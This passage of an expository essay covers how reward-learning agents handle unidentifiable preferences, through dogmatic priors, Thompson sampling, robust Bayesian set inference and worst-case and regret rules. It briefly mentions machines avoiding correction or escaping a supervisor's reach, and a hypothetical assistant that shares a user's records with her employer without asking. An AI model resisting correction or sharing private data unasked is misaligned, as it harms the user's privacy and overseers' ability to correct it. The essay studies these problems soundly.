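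Some proposals try to make machines accept correction without relying on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives every action two versions, one that refuses updates to the machine's goal and one that accepts them. The reward for either version is the refusing version's value under the original goal, and accepting adds a small bonus δ. Accepting therefore always scores δ higher, even when an update would leave the machine much less able to achieve its original goal. The machine gets this reward when it selects the action, and its discount factor is zero, so nothing later affects its choice.

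A machine like this still depends on people to notice mistakes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that no policy does well under every reward function unless it somehow depends on the true one. Outside correction can supply that dependence. A supervisor who can replace the machine's policy with any other can often limit how badly things go, provided the machine's early actions haven't closed off the good outcomes. The same work calls it optimistic to assume the supervisor can do this, because a machine may avoid correction or move out of the supervisor's reach.

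### The dogmatic prior

A prior can also keep a learner from collecting available evidence. The best-known example concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives positive probability to every environment in a class that includes all computable ones. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and chooses actions to maximize the expected total. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable prior can make AIXI stick to almost any computable policy, including very bad ones. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the proof to a wider range of settings.

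Take any policy, such as always booking the bus. For every environment, imagine a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 for ever after the first departure from it. Leike's *dogmatic prior* moves most of the probability from the environments to their twins and leaves a small share ε behind. While the agent follows the policy, an environment and its twin predict the same observations, so the odds between them never change. Departing from the policy is worth at most

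$$\varepsilon \times 1 + (1 - \varepsilon) \times 0 = \varepsilon$$

so the agent will keep to the policy for as long as it expects to earn more than ε from it.

If ε is 0.05, a machine with this prior assigns a 95 per cent probability to Ruth closing her account for good after a single train booking. It keeps booking buses that earn 0.1 each, even if trains would earn 0.9, so it never makes the one train booking that would show this belief is wrong.

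This prior satisfies Cromwell's rule because it gives the true environment a positive probability. The machine's forecasts about the policy it follows also become accurate, as the merging theorem would suggest. The machine stays wrong only about actions it never takes. Leike and Hutter built the prior to make a theoretical point, and their theorem doesn't show that ordinary priors are this extreme. The machine that passed on Ruth's records without asking had a milder form of the same problem.

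Pareto optimality is too weak a standard of good behaviour to exclude dogmatic agents. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class of environments contains all computable ones, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes other policies.

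The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward would justify. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. The bus machine would draw an environment without the punishment about 5 per cent of the time, so it would soon try a train. Leike proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to the value of the best policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends it for this problem.

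Exploration can lead to permanent mistakes. If Ruth really would close her account after one train booking, booking one to find out would be a disaster. Leike's guarantee that total loss grows more slowly than time applies only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes. The agent could not recover from passing Ruth's records to her employer to see whether she objects, because nobody can make the employer forget them.

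### Feedback that separates the hypotheses

The most direct way to limit the prior's influence is to collect feedback whose probability depends on λ. For Ruth, a timetable on which speed and quiet vary separately would do this. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this kind of ambiguity, which comes from observing someone in too few environments, from ambiguity that no environment can remove. Any choice is optimal for someone who is indifferent to everything, so a learner that assumes people always choose optimally can never rule out indifference. Under the Bradley–Terry rule it can, because an indifferent person would choose each option about half the time.

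Waiting for varied feedback to turn up may not be enough. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it, and a learner tries to infer the follower's rewards. If the leader is passive, two sets of rewards that call for different strategies can produce the same responses even with infinite data. The learner has to choose the leader's policies itself, in order to provoke informative responses. This takes many rounds. The paper constructs a game with d unknown reward coefficients in which, after K interactions, any method can expect to fall short of the best policy by at least

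$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}}$$

for some values of the coefficients, where R_max is the maximum reward. With 100 coefficients, reducing this bound to a thousandth of R_max takes about 52,000 interactions.

A learner can ask fewer questions by asking only about differences that affect its decisions. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and Tschiatschek, 2021) describes a method that uses a Bayesian model of the reward to find the policies that could plausibly be the best. It then chooses the question expected to reveal most about how much those policies differ in total reward. In the paper's experiments, this method matched or outperformed earlier ones with far fewer questions. Ruth's machine would use it to ask about *a* − *b* instead of *a* + *b*.

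Sometimes a decision doesn't require all the information missing from the data. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, study how a central bank should choose a path of interest rates when its data leave some effects of policy undetermined. They show that if the bank announces its path in advance, the best choice depends on several kinds of policy shock taken together, so the bank doesn't need to distinguish between them.

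These methods deal with the cause of the problem, and they are the best available when someone can easily ask a good question. But they can only separate hypotheses the learner already considers. If the reward function of Ruth's machine has no term for stairs, no method of choosing questions will lead the machine to ask about them. "Plausibly the best" also means plausible to the learner, so a confident but mistaken prior can keep a question from ever looking worthwhile. And if the learner is unsure how answers reflect values, more answers may leave it just as unsure as before.

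### Reporting the whole set

When no more feedback is available, a learner can at least report how much of its conclusion comes from the prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, keep a single prior for φ, since the data will correct it, and replace the part of the prior that data cannot revise with every distribution that puts all its probability on the identified set. Bayes' rule then gives a set of posteriors. The lowest probability that these posteriors assign to a proposition is the posterior probability that it holds throughout the identified set, and the highest is the posterior probability that it holds somewhere in the identified set.

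In the example of Ruth's ratings, the app drops everything after the decimal point. Suppose the machine has limited data and assigns equal probability to an average recorded rating, φ, of 6.4 or 6.6. Her real average is between 6.4 and 7.4 in the first case and between 6.6 and 7.6 in the second. The probability that it is above 6.5 is at least one half, because the whole second range is above 6.5. It can be as high as 1, because the prior can also put all the probability in the first case on values above 6.5. Depending on the prior, the machine's best estimate of the real average could be anything from 6.5 to 7.5. With more data, the uncertainty about φ disappears and this range of estimates converges to the true identified set.

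Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, suggest reporting these ranges next to the ordinary Bayesian results. Because a posterior can move even when the data identify nothing, they also suggest a better check, changing the prior within the identified set to see how far the posterior moves.

Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, extend the approach to choices from a list of options, where the choice probabilities may depend smoothly on circumstances such as price or distance. They put a flexible prior on the probabilities themselves and work out which values are compatible with each possible set of probabilities. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the true identified set, and the prior's effect on that set fades.

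Their method also gives a warning that ordinary Bayesian inference lacks. If no values are compatible with the probabilities, the identified set is empty, and the posterior probability that it is empty becomes a reliable sign that the model is wrong. This would reveal the error in the machine that had only the speed and thrift hypotheses while Ruth took the train 60 per cent of the time, because neither hypothesis predicts that share. It would not detect a wrong model that fits the probabilities perfectly, such as a planner that reverses Ruth's wishes.

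Inference about the set limits conclusions to what the data settle, which can be very little. If *a* and *b* can be any numbers that add up to 1, the range for each is infinite. Even when the range is narrow, a machine that has to act needs some way to choose among the values inside it.

### Preparing for the worst case

One way to choose is to take the action that does best under the least favourable prior in the set. Statisticians call this *Γ-minimax*, where Γ is the set of priors. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) describes it as lying between two older rules. It is ordinary Bayesian choice when Γ contains one prior, and *minimax*, which guards against the worst outcome however improbable, when Γ contains every prior.

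With Giacomini and Kitagawa's set of priors, the largest expected loss from an action a has a convenient form, which Giacomini and colleagues derive:

$$\int \Bigl[\, \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda(\varphi)} L(a; \varphi, \lambda) \Bigr]\; p(\varphi \mid D)\; d\varphi$$

Here L is the loss and Λ(φ) is the set of λ that are possible given φ. The learner averages over what the data can settle and assumes the worst about everything else. To compute this, it can draw values of φ from the posterior, find the λ with the highest loss for each, and average those losses.

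For Ruth's new service, assume that she doesn't dislike either speed or quiet. Her values then lie somewhere between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Design | Reward if her values are (0.2, 0.8) | Lowest possible reward | Largest possible shortfall from the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed machine's, (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet machine's, (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal amounts, (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
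| Best for her true values, (0.24, 0.97) | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The worst-case rule picks equal amounts of speed and quiet. This design is worth 0.12 less to Ruth than the best one, but it is safe whatever her values are. The quiet machine does better in her case because its untested prior happened to be nearly right. Her past choices have also tested this equal combination, since the old trains had more of both than the old buses. If we allow either value to be negative, every other design could be arbitrarily bad for her.

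Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply the same idea to many kinds of feedback and many uses of a learned reward. In their example, Alice values three objects on a road, and the learner has to estimate how strongly she prefers one way of driving to another. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the reward functions that still fit give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner can't be sure which way she prefers. The worst-case rule gives the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Most current methods pick any reward function that fits, and so could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

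They call the remaining worst-case error the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the task. An engineer can use it to tell when the learned reward isn't fit for its purpose. If the error is too large, the engineer has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm only covers comparing two policies, and they expect other tasks to need different algorithms.

The main drawback of worst-case rules is their caution. A machine that guards against the worst reward would never share Ruth's records, even if the chance that she minds were one in a billion. The rule can also keep a machine from doing useful things. If a day trip is worth 10 under one reward function and −1 under another, and staying at home is worth 0 under both, the machine would choose staying at home.

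Minimising *regret*, the shortfall from what would have been best, is less cautious. Staying at home could mean a regret of 10 and the trip a regret of only 1, so this rule selects the trip. Kitagawa and Martinalli derive a version that averages the worst-case regret over the posterior for φ. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, minimise either the worst loss or the worst regret over the identified set, and show that their rules can outperform others that seem natural. But no rule of this kind uses probabilities inside the set. One far-fetched reward function can therefore determine the choice, so deciding which hypotheses to allow matters as much as the prior did.

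A machine that chooses by the worst case can also make a plan and later reject it. Suppose it has to book a fast, noisy train, a slow, quiet coach or an expensive taxi for its user, without knowing whether she prefers speed or quiet. It loses 1 if it picks the wrong one of the train and the coach, and 0.6 if it picks the taxi. The worst case is 1 for both the train and the coach, so it books the taxi. But it could plan to toss a coin and book the train on heads and the coach on tails. That plan loses 0.5 on average whichever she prefers, so it beats the taxi. Once the coin lands heads, though, the worst case for the train is 1 again, so the machine would switch to the taxi.

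Giacomini and colleagues explain that the best plan before seeing the data may differ from the best action afterwards. The best action afterwards is much easier to compute, but choosing this way can lead to *inadmissible* rules, such as always booking the taxi. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule is never worse and sometimes better.

### The case for a well-chosen prior

Full ambiguity allows every possible prior, including many that nobody believes, such as one that puts all its probability on an extreme value. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) gives this as a reason to be dissatisfied with it. People often know something about the quantities their data can't identify. In one example the paper discusses, Baumeister and Hamilton needed a prior for how strongly wages affect the supply of labour. They used earlier studies of individual workers to choose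 one that puts 90 per cent probability on values between 0.1 and 2.2. Ignoring such knowledge would be wasteful, but it may not justify the exact shape of a single prior.

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig therefore start from a benchmark prior and apply the worst-case rule only to priors within a certain radius of it, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A radius of zero gives ordinary Bayesian choice, and a very large radius restores full ambiguity if the benchmark covers the whole identified set. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) provides a general framework for sets of priors between these extremes.

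Suppose the benchmark probability that Ruth minds sharing her records is 1 per cent. With a radius of 0.05, the set includes probabilities up to about 5.5 per cent. Passing on the records still has a positive expected value at that level, so the machine passes them on. Once the radius exceeds about 0.12, the set includes probabilities above 9.1 per cent, and the machine keeps the records private.

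An engineer has to choose the radius, and the data can't correct that choice either. The proposal is to set it by asking experts for a range instead of a single number. An engineer who thinks that up to 5.5 per cent of passengers might mind would arrive at 0.05. A question about a range is probably easier to answer and to criticise than one about the exact shape of a prior. However, no radius helps with a hypothesis that the benchmark excludes, because any prior that gives that hypothesis positive probability is infinitely far from the benchmark.

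There is also some evidence that averaging over uncertainty works well in practice. In simulations based on US monetary policy, Kitagawa and Martinalli compared a Bayesian rule with the common practice of treating the best estimates as exact. The Bayesian rule did better for 95.1 to 99.9 per cent of the parameter values they tried. The median regret from the common practice was almost eight times as high in one policy setting and three times as high in another. They drew the parameter values from a posterior distribution, so the comparison is less informative about how the rule would do if the prior were badly wrong.

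The best reason to use a single prior is that it can include evidence from outside the learner's feedback. If a survey found that 30 per cent of passengers object to sharing their travel records, Ruth's machine should start with a probability of about 30 per cent that she objects, which is enough to make it keep her records private and ask her when it can. But the figure describes the people who answered the survey, and if Ruth belongs to a group that the survey missed, the machine won't discover the mistake from her journeys.
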